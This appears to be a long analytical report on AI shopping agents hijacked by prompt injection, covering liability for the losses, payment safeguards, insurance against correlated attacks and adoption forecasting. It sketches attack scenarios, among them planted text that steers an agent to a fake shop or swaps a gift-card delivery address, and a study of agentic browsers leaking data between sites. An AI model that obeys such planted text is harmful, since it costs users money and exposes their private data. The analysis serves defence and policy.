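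Some buyers will use these uncertainties to get out of purchases they regret. In *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), Davis Wright Tremaine predicts that people whose agents choose the wrong hotel or handbag will turn to returns and chargebacks. Goodwin thinks some buyers who are merely disappointed will claim that the merchant failed to deliver what they ordered. Payment processors might also penalize merchants that get too many chargebacks.

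Hijacks may be a small share of complaints. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million purchases by agents include 20 hijacks, 300 honest mistakes and 80 purchases that buyers later lie about. If all 400 buyers report a hijack, only one in 20 is right. A bank that can't tell the cases apart must either refund all 400, including 380 that involved no attacker, or refuse them all, including the 20 victims of crime. The agent's log of the pages it read could show which purchases came after the agent read planted text, but the provider holds the log and might have to pay if it confirms a hijack.

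### Spending limits and proof of identity

Payment companies are trying to prevent these disputes and make them easier to settle. In June 2026, Visa connected its network to ChatGPT so that agents could eventually pay almost any merchant that accepts its cards. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that users will have spending limits, required approvals and lists of approved merchants. Mastercard has introduced similar features on a smaller scale, including agents that buy services for businesses.

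A $50 limit would have stopped the purchase of $200 of gift cards, and so would a list of approved merchants that left out the gift-card shop. According to Goodwin, Visa also requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records. A company that follows these rules will probably avoid fines from Visa, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

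Agents also need to identify themselves to shops, many of which block automated visitors. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a method called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests and the website checks the signature. This helps a shop distinguish a real ChatGPT agent from a criminal's bot that imitates one. It doesn't reveal a hijack, because a hijacked agent's signature is still valid.

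Visa plans to handle disputes much as it does now. Its chief product and strategy officer, Jack Forestell, told Ortutay and Sweet that the essential questions are whether the customer intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged a possible gap when both did their part but something went wrong "in the middle", which is where a hijack happens. He said Visa was changing its payment tokens and the data it collects to prevent such problems. Those changes may make the problems less common, but they don't settle who pays when one still occurs.

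### ChatGPT Wallet asks every time

OpenAI's second attempt at payments, after it withdrew Instant Checkout, requires a person to approve each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet launched on 13 November 2026 for adults in the US who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how it works:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
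3. The user approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, which creates a record of what the agent may buy.
4. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date.
5. The agent pays with the token, and the charge goes to the real card.

Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number, so a thief can't steal it from them. The approval step protects against hijacks more than hiding the number does, because a user who asked for ink and sees $200 of gift cards will probably refuse.

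A careful attacker would make the purchase look normal. The planted text could send the agent to a fake shop that offers the correct ink at the usual price, giving the user little reason to object. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that purchases keep the card's existing protections "for eligible disputes", and Constantin gives a defective item as an example. If the ink never arrives, the user can dispute the payment as a failed delivery without having to prove a hijack. But if the attacker runs a real shop and sends genuine ink at twice the usual price, existing protections offer little help, because the user approved the purchase and received the goods.

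The user might also approve a hijacked gift card purchase if they had wanted gift cards. Suppose they ask for $200 of them as a present, and planted text makes the agent change the email address that receives the codes. The items, total and card would all be correct. If the user misses the changed address and approves the purchase with a fingerprint, the fingerprint is good evidence that they authorised the payment. Requiring approval should make hijacked purchases rarer, but it could make refunds harder to get for those that still happen.

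Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time, rather than approve each one. Forestell similarly imagines an agent that, after a thousand approvals, asks whether it can stop checking. If all thousand purchases were harmless, the user is likely to say yes, and may already have stopped reading the requests closely.

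### What a signature proves

Once users stop approving each purchase, payment companies need evidence of what users delegated to their agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides it through mandates, which are signed records of what the user asked for and approved. Altering a mandate invalidates its signature, as it did in SET, the card industry's abandoned protocol from the 1990s. This prevents both the user and the provider from later misstating the spending limit the user set.

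If the user in the example signed a mandate for printer ink costing up to $50, payment software that checks each purchase against the mandate can block the gift cards before any money moves. This is the best use of a mandate, but it depends on how precise the mandate is. A mandate for "office supplies and gifts, up to $250" would allow the gift cards.

If nothing blocks the purchase, the signed mandate proves that the agent exceeded its instructions. The user could still have to pay, because the rule for relatives and colleagues makes a customer liable when someone with access to the card exceeds the customer's permission. To get a refund, the user would also have to show that an attacker caused the purchase, or a different rule would have to apply.

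Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that even when a purchase stays within the user's limits, a signature can't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest. In Wagman's example, an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised the spending, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

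Companies' records of a purchase can also be accurate but unconnected. The Conversation's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing links the charge to that task. The agent may have used a general permission that the user granted weeks earlier and that the retailer had no reason to doubt.

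The article proposes a signed record that links the user's account, the agent and the task, and includes limits that other companies' software can check before each action. This would help distinguish a real hijack from a false claim of one. It would not settle who should pay for a proven hijack, which is a choice about fairness and incentives.

### Where should the loss fall?

One argument for leaving the loss with the user is that they chose the agent, decided how much access to give it and know best what the instruction meant. Another is that someone who is sure of a refund may write vaguer instructions or approve purchases without looking. Aaron Painter, the head of an identity-verification company, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks already treat an authorised agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility. He recommends giving the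 agent its own account with a small balance, which limits how much the user can lose.

Users can check each purchase an agent makes, but they can't inspect the hidden text on a page or retrain the model. If people make 50 million purchases through agents and spend ten seconds checking each one, they spend about 139,000 hours, worth $2.8 million at $20 an hour. If hijacks would otherwise cost $3 million, the checks cost almost as much as the losses they prevent, even if they catch every hijack.

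The agent's provider can probably prevent hijacks more cheaply than each user can, because one improvement protects all of its users. Wagman suggests settling liability in advance on this basis, much as the card industry did when it shifted liability for chip cards. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York argued at a November 2026 conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

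Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to find where it departed from the task the user had authorised. If the agent changed course without checking with the user, responsibility would shift towards the developer, by analogy with product liability and an employer's liability for its staff. California's AB 316 already prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves merely by saying that it acted autonomously. Providers can reasonably object that some instructions are too vague and that they can't foresee every trick. Yao also warns that unpredictable liability could discourage innovation.

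Some providers may already have duties under payment law. Under the CFPB's FAQs, a company counts as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers, even if it doesn't hold the customer's money. It must then investigate errors and refund unauthorised transfers. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) advises developers to consider these duties. They may not apply to OpenAI, because the card networks issue the tokens for ChatGPT Wallet, but they might apply to a company that issued its own payment credentials.

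Merchants will bear many of the losses through chargebacks if nobody changes the rules. A shop that sells gift cards could reduce fraud by delaying large orders to new email addresses, but it can't see what the agent read on another website, and it delivered what the agent ordered. Large merchants may be able to pass the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but Goodwin doubts that small ones have the bargaining power. Merchants can also block agents. Amazon doesn't let outside agents buy on its site, and United Airlines said in November that it would stop them from booking tickets, according to Constantin. These companies may have reasons besides avoiding chargebacks, such as keeping control of their customers.

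The case for making banks pay is that customers already turn to them, and they can spread many small losses across millions of accounts. Banks can also spot unusual payments, such as a first purchase of $200 in gift cards. But they can't see what the user asked the agent to do. If banks had to refund every hijacked payment and couldn't recover the money, some would ban customers from using their cards with agents, which Goodwin notes they can do.

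The best arrangement would probably be for the bank to refund the user quickly and then recover the money from the agent's provider if the logs show a hijack. The user would not have to identify the company at fault, and the provider would have a reason to prevent future attacks. Freshfields suggests that banks consider contracts with agent developers to share such losses. The contracts would have to give banks access to the logs, or a provider could avoid paying by withholding the evidence. They would also need a penalty for false claims.

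The Consumer Bankers Association would prefer the industry to write its own common rules for everyone involved, including developers and merchants. Card networks have done this successfully for decades. Wagman doubts that it will work as well for liability, because every company that helps to write the rules would prefer another to bear the loss. Users would then be the easiest party to assign the loss to, because they have no part in writing the rules. At least one company already offers more protection than the law requires. Kiplinger reported in November that American Express was the only credit card provider to protect customers against incorrect purchases by AI.

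## Can losses from hijacked agents be insured, and which cannot be repaid?

A bank, shop or AI company that has to refund purchases made by hijacked agents may want an insurer to share the risk. Large banks don't need this for ordinary card fraud, because they can pay for it out of their income. But a small company that sells or uses agents might not survive a month of heavy losses, and without insurance it may not let agents handle money. Insurers sell such cover to businesses in 2026. They find it harder to cover attacks that hit many customers at once, and a payment can't make a leaked message private again.

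### A million users and two kinds of bad year

An insurer needs loss data to set a price, many separate risks so that losses average out, and a maximum loss it can bear. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that losses should be accidental, that policyholders should not cause them on purpose, and that customers must be willing to pay the premium.

Insurers have few past claims involving AI agents, which makes the risk hard to price, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The data also go out of date quickly, because many people have since stopped using the models that were hijacked last year. Car insurers can learn from last year's crashes because this year's cars are much the same.

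*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that recorded incidents of AI misuse and harmful output roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80 per cent over the period, though the researchers consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. Rare, large losses are harder to insure than frequent, small ones, even if the expected total is the same. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents.

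Total losses vary much more from year to year when one attack can hit every user at once. Suppose a million people use an agent and each has an expected loss of $10 a year. If hijacks are independent, each user might have a 2 per cent chance of losing $500. About 20,000 people then lose money each year, and the total stays close to $10 million. Suppose instead that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of one attack that takes $500 from everyone. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but in most years nobody loses anything, and a year with an attack costs $500 million.

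| | Independent hijacks | One attack on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss in a typical year | About $10 million | Nothing |
| Loss in a one-in-50 bad year | About $10.1 million | $500 million |
| Standard deviation | About $70,000 | About $70 million |

An insurer that charged each user $12 would make money if hijacks were independent. If they all happened at once, one bad year would cost $500 million, which is more than 40 years of premiums. That year might come before the insurer had built up savings, so it would have to keep most of the $500 million available from the start. If investors wanted an extra 8 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, the premium would rise to about $46, and many users would rather go without insurance than pay that much to cover an average loss that was still $10.

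An insurer can't eliminate the risk of a shared failure by signing up more users. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that as an insurer adds policies, the variance of the average claim approaches *q*(1 − *q*)*d*² rather than zero, where *q* is the probability of a shared failure and *d* is the amount it adds to the average claim. In the example, *q* is 0.02 and *d* is $500, so the standard deviation is $70 per user whether there are a million users or a billion.

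The insurer could instead limit its total payout to $50 million a year. It could then survive an attack on everyone, but that is the attack customers have most reason to fear, and each user would get back only $50 of the $500.

Real attacks would probably fall between these extremes, because agents don't all visit the same pages. But agents are more alike than people are. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies' models account for over 80 per cent of deployments. They point out that employees can fall for fake emails too, but no single update changes how all employees think at the same time.

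A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world in 2024, and Trout and colleagues put the American losses at tens of billions of dollars. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters of up to about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. They suggest covering the larger ones with government guarantees, bonds whose investors lose money when a disaster happens, and a mutual insurer owned by AI developers.

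Spending limits could keep shopping losses well below that level. If one attack took $50 from each of 100 million users, the total would be $5 billion. That would badly hurt whoever had promised refunds, but the insurance industry could absorb it. Spending limits therefore help insurers as well as users, because they cap losses in a bad year.

### What insurers cover, and what they leave out

The new policies are mostly for businesses. Leung and colleagues report that AIUC offers liability cover of up to $50 million, tied to an audit against its own safety standard. Fortune (2025) reported that the auditors try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, and that the price depends on how safe the agent proves to be. Insurers have used this approach with electrical equipment. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with its fire hazards, and the laboratory's mark became a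 test of whether a product was insurable.

In January, Armilla (2026) raised its limit on cover to $25 million per organisation and included autonomous agents. In April, Cowbell (2026) launched a policy that explicitly covers AI incidents, with limits of up to $10 million, for American firms with yearly revenue between $250 million and $1 billion.

Cowbell's November policy for small and medium-sized American businesses comes closer to what a hijacked agent's owner would need. It covers attackers' manipulation of an agent and may repay money lost directly in a transaction as a result, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). Before offering cover, Cowbell considers how closely a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls apply to them. The policy is "non-admitted", which generally means that no state guarantee fund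 will pay claims if the insurer fails.

Start-ups are combining insurance with testing or supervision. Harbor launched in October with $10 million in funding, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). It wants to monitor every agent a company runs and block bad actions. It would then insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). To set a price, Klaimee asks a company 30 questions about how it manages its agent and runs more than 100 tests, including prompt injections.

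These limits would easily cover a few bad purchases, but not the losses of a company whose million users each lost $500. Even AIUC's $50 million would pay for only a tenth of that. A person who shops with an agent also can't claim on a policy that a business bought for its own losses. Insurance might still help that person indirectly, by making a small AI company willing to promise refunds.

A business with insurance may still have to argue about which policy applies. Armilla and the insurer Chaucer sell a package that pairs $10 million of cyber cover with $25 million or more for AI, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. Armilla explains that the AI policy covers an agent's actions only where no cyber event has occurred. The cyber policy covers break-ins. A hijack has features of both, because an outsider takes control but the agent uses access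 its owner had given it. Leung and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a prompt injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer system under an ordinary cyber policy. Chaucer and Armilla have agreed in advance how to divide mixed losses, which should reduce the arguments.

Many older policies don't mention AI, and insurers call any protection they give against AI losses "silent" cover. Silent cover doesn't guarantee payment, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that it could leave businesses disputing claims with their insurers.

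Other insurers now exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that one of them removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which the form defines broadly. The same exclusion also applies to a category that can include some invasions of privacy. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors.

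*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most businesses haven't checked theirs. But Claims Journal found in August that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, and seldom adding exclusions. These reports are compatible because they describe different kinds of policy, and a hijacked agent is more likely to lead to a claim on a cyber policy than on a general liability policy.

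Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers said they covered the threat in 53 per cent of these and excluded it in 20 per cent, and they were silent or unclear in the other 27 per cent. The 53 per cent is an upper limit, because the researchers relied on marketing material, which can describe broader cover than the contract provides.

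None of the products publicly covers losses that build up across many policyholders when one AI model fails. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of model suppliers for now. A business might therefore be insured if a planted page hijacks only its own agent, but not if the attack exploits a fault in a model that thousands of businesses use. The business may not know which kind of attack it suffered until long after it files the claim.

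### Setting a price from an agent's records

An insurer that can't rely on past claims might be able to price cover from the agent's behaviour. Xu and colleagues propose doing this with traces, which are records of each action an agent took during a task. The model's name is a poor guide to risk, because a model that is harmless in a test environment can cause ruinous losses in a finance department.

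In their method, software first sorts each action by type, such as reading, sending a message, moving money or deleting data. It then scores how hard the action would be to undo, how widely it could do damage, how uncertain its effects are, how late in the task it comes and how clearly the agent caused the result. The score for irreversibility multiplies the others, so an action that only reads a page counts as zero. The software combines this with the value of the customer's assets to estimate the probability *p* of a loss and its size *S*. If the policy has a deductible *D* and a limit *C*, and the loss is larger than the deductible, the basic calculation is

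expected claim = *p* × min(*S* − *D*, *C*)

The full version also allows for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss and for any share the customer agrees to bear. If a task has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $5,000 loss, and the policy has a $500 deductible and a $3,000 limit, the expected claim is $30. The insurer then adds a margin for its costs and for rare, very large losses.

In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 business tasks, this method cut the average pricing error to $569, from about $17,700 when everyone using the same product was charged the same price. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. However, the losses came from a simulator and from rules the researchers wrote, because no real claims history for agents exists. On 5,000 real records of coding agents, the risk score identified the riskier of two tasks only about 64 per cent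 of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The traces may be more useful for preventing losses than for setting premiums. Xu and colleagues also used the score to decide when a person should review an action or when the agent should first try it in isolation. In 1,000 real coding traces, this cut the average of the worst 5 per cent of estimated losses by 72 per cent.

The method works only for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions, since an insurer can't learn much from tasks that have nothing in common. An agent allowed only to reorder groceries from three shops could qualify, but many browsing agents are meant to log in anywhere and do whatever the user asks, and those probably could not. Hijacks are harder to assess, because a thousand harmless traces are little evidence about an attack nobody has tried yet. Browsing records would also contain much that users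 might not want an insurer to see.

### A simulated market with and without insurance

Businesses say they want this cover. According to Trout and colleagues, about 60 per cent of business leaders in one survey said they had slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. In another survey, by the Geneva Association, an insurance think-tank, over 90 per cent said they needed insurance against the risks of generative AI. But respondents did not have to buy anything, and neither result shows how many more businesses would use AI if they could buy insurance.

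Yuan, Wei and colleagues tried to estimate this with a simulation in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (August 2026). They invented 300 firms in 11 industries and had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, make each firm's decisions over 300 simulated days. The firms could choose among four AI suppliers. In one version of the market, they could also buy insurance from four private insurers or a fallback provider, while the other version had no insurance. The researchers ran each version three times in matched pairs, so the firms in both versions started out the same and faced the same underlying risks.

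The losses came from a real AI agent that carried out more than 68,000 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, in an isolated workspace. Software checked for mistakes and converted them into monetary losses. By the end, 84.38 per cent of firms used AI in the market with insurance, against 74.97 per cent in the market without it. With insurance, the average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.33 to 1.33.

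In the simulation, insurance mostly led firms to adopt AI sooner, and many firms without insurance adopted it later. The gap in adoption between the two markets averaged about 29 percentage points over the whole period but had narrowed to 9 by the end. This difference in timing matters much more when forecasting adoption two years ahead than twenty.

The three final gaps were all in the same direction, at 5.92, 13.38 and 8.93 percentage points, but with only three runs the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is about zero to 19 points. More runs would narrow the interval but would not make the simulated firms more realistic. The researchers programmed uninsured losses to increase a firm's "panic" and insurance payments to reduce it, so some of the effect was built into the model. They tested whether the results resembled known patterns, such as the S-shaped adoption curve, but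 a simulation can produce a realistic curve even if its assumptions are wrong.

Yuan and colleagues also held moral hazard constant, so insured firms did not become more careless with their agents. In a real market, some might stop checking their agents' work, which would raise claims and premiums. The researchers excluded adverse selection, in which the firms with the riskiest agents are the keenest to buy insurance. Both problems could reduce the benefit. The losses came from each firm's own failed office tasks, not from hijacks, so the simulation didn't test how insurers would cope with an attacker who found one trick that worked on every firm.

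Some empirical evidence shows that insurance encourages people to take worthwhile risks. Yuan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Ghana in which rainfall insurance led farmers to invest more in risky production. A farmer deciding how much to plant is very different from a company deciding whether an agent may pay its bills, but the experiment makes a positive effect more plausible. Forecasts shouldn't treat the simulation's figure of 9 percentage points as a measurement.

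### What a refund can't restore

Insurance and refunds work best when a hijack causes only financial loss. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that browsing agents can reach healthcare portals and social media as well as bank accounts. A bank can refund stolen money and issue a new card, but it can't replace a customer's medical history once that has been exposed.

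| Harm | What money can pay for | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen money | A full refund | Lost time and some worry |
| Leaked private messages | Compensation and legal help | Other people have read them |
| Leaked medical records | Compensation and legal help | An employer or relative knows the diagnosis |
| Leaked work data | Investigation and clients' claims | A competitor knows the plans, and the employee may lose a job |
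| Lost email or social media account | Help with recovering it | Lost messages and photographs, and messages sent in the user's name |

The last two columns can differ widely. Suppose a hijacked agent forwards messages about a patient's HIV test to the patient's employer. A court might award damages, but the employer would still know about the test. Losses from leaks also vary much more than losses from card theft. Most people's inboxes contain little that would interest a stranger, but a journalist's might identify a source who could go to prison. An insurer can agree to pay a fixed sum for each leak, but that sum would be too much for many victims and far too little for a few.

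Business policies pay for some of the consequences of a hijacked agent. Cowbell's new policy may cover the cost of investigating an incident, isolating the agent and settling claims. That could save a small company from bankruptcy after its agent leaked clients' records, but it would not restore the clients' privacy.

Since 1995, ordinary browsers have had a same-origin policy, which normally stops a website from reading information from another site open in the same browser, even if one page appears inside the other. This helps protect someone who visits a dubious site in one tab while logged in to a bank in another. An agent can weaken this protection if it can read both sites and carry information between them.

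Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They found that four could expose data from one site to another if a malicious page hijacked the agent. They demonstrated this on ChatGPT Atlas. They found the necessary conditions in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, but did not carry out a complete attack on those three.

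The study shows what a hijack could lead to, but not how often one would succeed. OpenAI has since closed Atlas, and newer models resist prompt injection better than those of early 2026. But when a browser relies on its agent to keep sites apart, its safety depends on how well the agent resists hijacks, whereas the same-origin policy separates sites without relying on anyone's judgement. Kohlbrenner concluded that "browser agents aren't ready for the public", according to the University of Washington. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser in the test but also the most limited, and the researchers knew of no clear way to remove the risk without making the agents less capable.

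Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Users can get part of the benefit by running the agent in a separate browser where they aren't logged in to anything important. That would work well for comparing hotels, but not for answering email, which Comet's users often asked the agent to do.

The history of card payments is a weaker guide here, because card fraud mostly caused losses that banks could repay. In the 2012 European survey, people who worried more about cybercrime were hardly more likely than others to keep their personal information offline. People may give an agent access to their private lives for much the same reason, since the convenience is immediate and a leak is hard to imagine. They may regret it later, when a refund scheme could do little to help.

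### One update for every copy

AI companies do have an advantage that banks lacked, because they can retrain the model or add a safeguard and send the change to every copy of an agent at once. OpenAI did this in 2025 to counter the resignation-letter attack. A bank can change its fraud software overnight, but it can't make millions of customers better at recognising a lie. An agent's provider may also be able to watch for the same suspicious text or action across all its users' sessions, whereas a bank sees only the payment at the end of a scam.

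This could greatly reduce the losses from the attack on a million users. If the attack would take ten days to spread evenly through that group, and the provider stopped it after six hours, it would reach 25,000 people and cost $12.5 million instead of $500 million. An insurer could cover that loss far more easily, and would have good reason to charge less for an agent whose provider could react that quickly.

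But a provider has to notice the attack first. Stolen money usually produces a complaint, while the victim of a leak may never find out, and an attacker who wants information can take their time. Monitoring every session also gives the provider more of the private data that users are afraid of losing. Central updates can spread faults as quickly as fixes, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers. Even if the provider responds within six hours, the attacker will already have reached 25,000 people's agents. Those people can get their $500 back, but an update can't make their messages private again if the attack copied them.

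## What adoption forecast follows?

A refund can make up for a stolen $500 but not for a leaked message, so people deciding whether to use an agent have to weigh both kinds of harm against the time it saves. Forecasters can start from that decision, estimate how many people in a population would choose to use an agent, and compare the result with what shoppers already do.

### When is an agent worth the risk?

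On average, a person gains from using an agent for a year if

B > sL + C + H

The values here are invented, to show how the parts compare.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value per year |
|---|---|---|
| B | Value of the time and money the agent saves | $100 (50 errands at $2 each) |
| L | Expected loss of money from hijacks | $10 |
| s | Share of that loss the user bears | 10%, with a $50 loss cap |
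| C | Value of the time spent checking the agent's work | $8 (30 seconds an errand, at $20 an hour) |
| H | Expected harm that money can't repay | $10 |

The $10 loss assumes that the agent reads two malicious pages a year, that each has a 1 per cent chance of hijacking it, and that a hijack costs $500 (2 × 0.01 × $500). If the user's loss is capped at $50 per hijack, the user bears $1 of the $10 and the provider bears $9, provided no other company has to pay it. The value for H assumes a one in 1,000 chance of a leak that the user would pay $10,000 to undo.

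The user's costs come to $19 with the cap and $28 without it, so the agent is worth using either way. The decision is more sensitive to the size of the benefit than to the cap. Someone who can do most of these errands just as fast without help might gain only $15 a year, so the agent wouldn't be worth using for them even with the cap.

The cap matters much more if a hijack can empty a $30,000 savings account. The expected loss is then $600 a year. With a $50 cap, the provider would bear $599 of that, so it would probably keep its agent away from savings accounts.

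Even the $9 a year is a lot for a payment business. If the user spends $2,000 a year through the agent, the provider needs 0.45 per cent of that spending to cover hijacks, about seven times the worldwide card fraud rate. To match the card rate, the agent would have to meet a malicious page about once every three and a half years instead of twice a year.

Providers might still be able to afford it. PayPal lost 42 cents per $100 in 2001 and survived because it collected $2.87 in fees. Perplexity offered Comet first to subscribers paying $200 a month and then to those paying $20. Even at the lower price, $9 is less than 4 per cent of a year's payments. Meta's Muse is free to download, so Meta might have to recover the money from merchants or advertisers.

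A low spending limit would reduce the provider's losses but would also block most purchases made through agents. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of Black Friday and Cyber Monday data from the fraud-screening company Forter, reports an average order of $218 for agents and $98 for people buying directly. Only 26 per cent of agent orders were under $50.

### From one decision to an adoption curve

In 1969 Frank Bass published an equation for how new products spread, and researchers have since adapted it in many ways. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, describe a version that allows for people who stop using the product. Without its term for random fluctuations, it is

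dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N) − dN

- N is the number of users, and dN/dt is how fast that number grows per year.
- M is the number of possible users.
- p is the pull of advertising and q is the pull of other users.
- d is the share of users who quit each year, so the last term is d multiplied by N.

At any time, M − N people could use the product but don't. Advertising brings in a fixed share of them each year, and the example of other users brings in a share that rises as the product spreads. The number of users levels off when as many people quit as join.

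With the illustrative values p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, use settles near 88 per cent of M if 5 per cent of users quit each year. At that level, about 4.4 per cent of M joins each year and the same number leaves. If 30 per cent quit each year, use settles near 34 per cent. A disappointing product can lose users faster than that, as ChatGPT Agent did when it lost three-quarters of its weekly users within months.

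Larger losses from prompt injection lower M, because only people who would gain overall from using the agent are possible users. Bad experiences and tiresome confirmation requests raise d. If the flaw were temporary and everyone waited for the fix, the same adoption curve would instead start later.

| Years after launch | Minor flaw, 5% quit yearly | Temporary flaw, everyone waits five years | Permanent flaw that halves M | Permanent flaw, 30% quit yearly |
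|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 6% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| 5 | 22% | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 63% | 22% | 32% | 22% |
| 20 | 87% | 83% | 44% | 32% |

All percentages are shares of the original M. A five-year wait for a fix greatly reduces the number of users at first but has almost no effect after twenty years, while the loss from a permanent flaw keeps growing. A permanent flaw would therefore reduce adoption by 2028 less than a long wait for a fix would.

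The equation treats people who quit as possible users who may come back. Someone whose agent leaked private messages may well never return, and each such person should be permanently subtracted from M. The equation also holds M fixed, although better agents would make more errands worth delegating.

### Why early data fit many curves

After one year, forecast adoption is 2.4 per cent if the flaw is minor and 2.1 per cent if many users quit. No ordinary survey could detect this difference, even though adoption is heading for 88 per cent in the first case and 34 per cent in the second.

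A ceiling barely affects growth until adoption gets near it. In the logistic curve, a simpler S-curve than Bass's, the growth rate is k(1 − y/L), where y is current adoption, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. If agents place 0.4 per cent of online orders, the growth rate is 0.96k with a ceiling of 10 per cent of orders and 0.992k with a ceiling of 50 per cent. Week-to-week noise would easily hide that difference.

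*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that if growth stays exponential until halfway to the ceiling, even perfect data from before that point fit every higher ceiling equally well. Early adopters may also behave differently from everyone else, in which case their data can't be used to predict what later groups will do. For example, people who paid $200 a month to try Comet may not behave like people who find an agent already installed in Chrome.

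Fitted curves have often failed for these reasons. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021, the recorded number was at least ten times that. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass model fitted early in the spread of solar panels missed later adoption by 47 per cent on average, while a model of individual households' decisions missed by 16 per cent.

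*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that the difficulty remains even if the Bass equation is exactly right. When people adopt mostly by imitating others, no unbiased estimate of M can be reliable until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak in new users. Baek and colleagues found a similar problem with flu seasons, which follow a similar equation. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of their forecasts of the peak's size were still wrong by more than 50 per cent. When they supplied the true size of the affected population, almost 90 per cent of the forecasts were within 50 per cent of the actual peak.

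The best way to improve an early forecast is to estimate M from something other than the curve. Researchers can use the decision rule to do this, by asking people which errands they would delegate, on what terms, and how much time that would save them.

### How much do agents buy now?

Many people already use AI to choose what to buy. Nearly half of online shoppers use AI before buying, according to PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (July 2026). The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that one in five shoppers began their Cyber Week shopping (Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday) with AI.

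Visits to shops through AI are still growing, but by a smaller percentage than before. On Black Friday 2025, AI-driven traffic to American shopping sites was up 805 per cent on the year before, according to Reuters' *AI helps drive record $11.8 billion in Black Friday online spending* (2025). Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a rise of 91 per cent a year later. That could mean that growth is slowing, but a 91 per cent rise from a larger base can add about as many visits as an 805 per cent rise from a small one.

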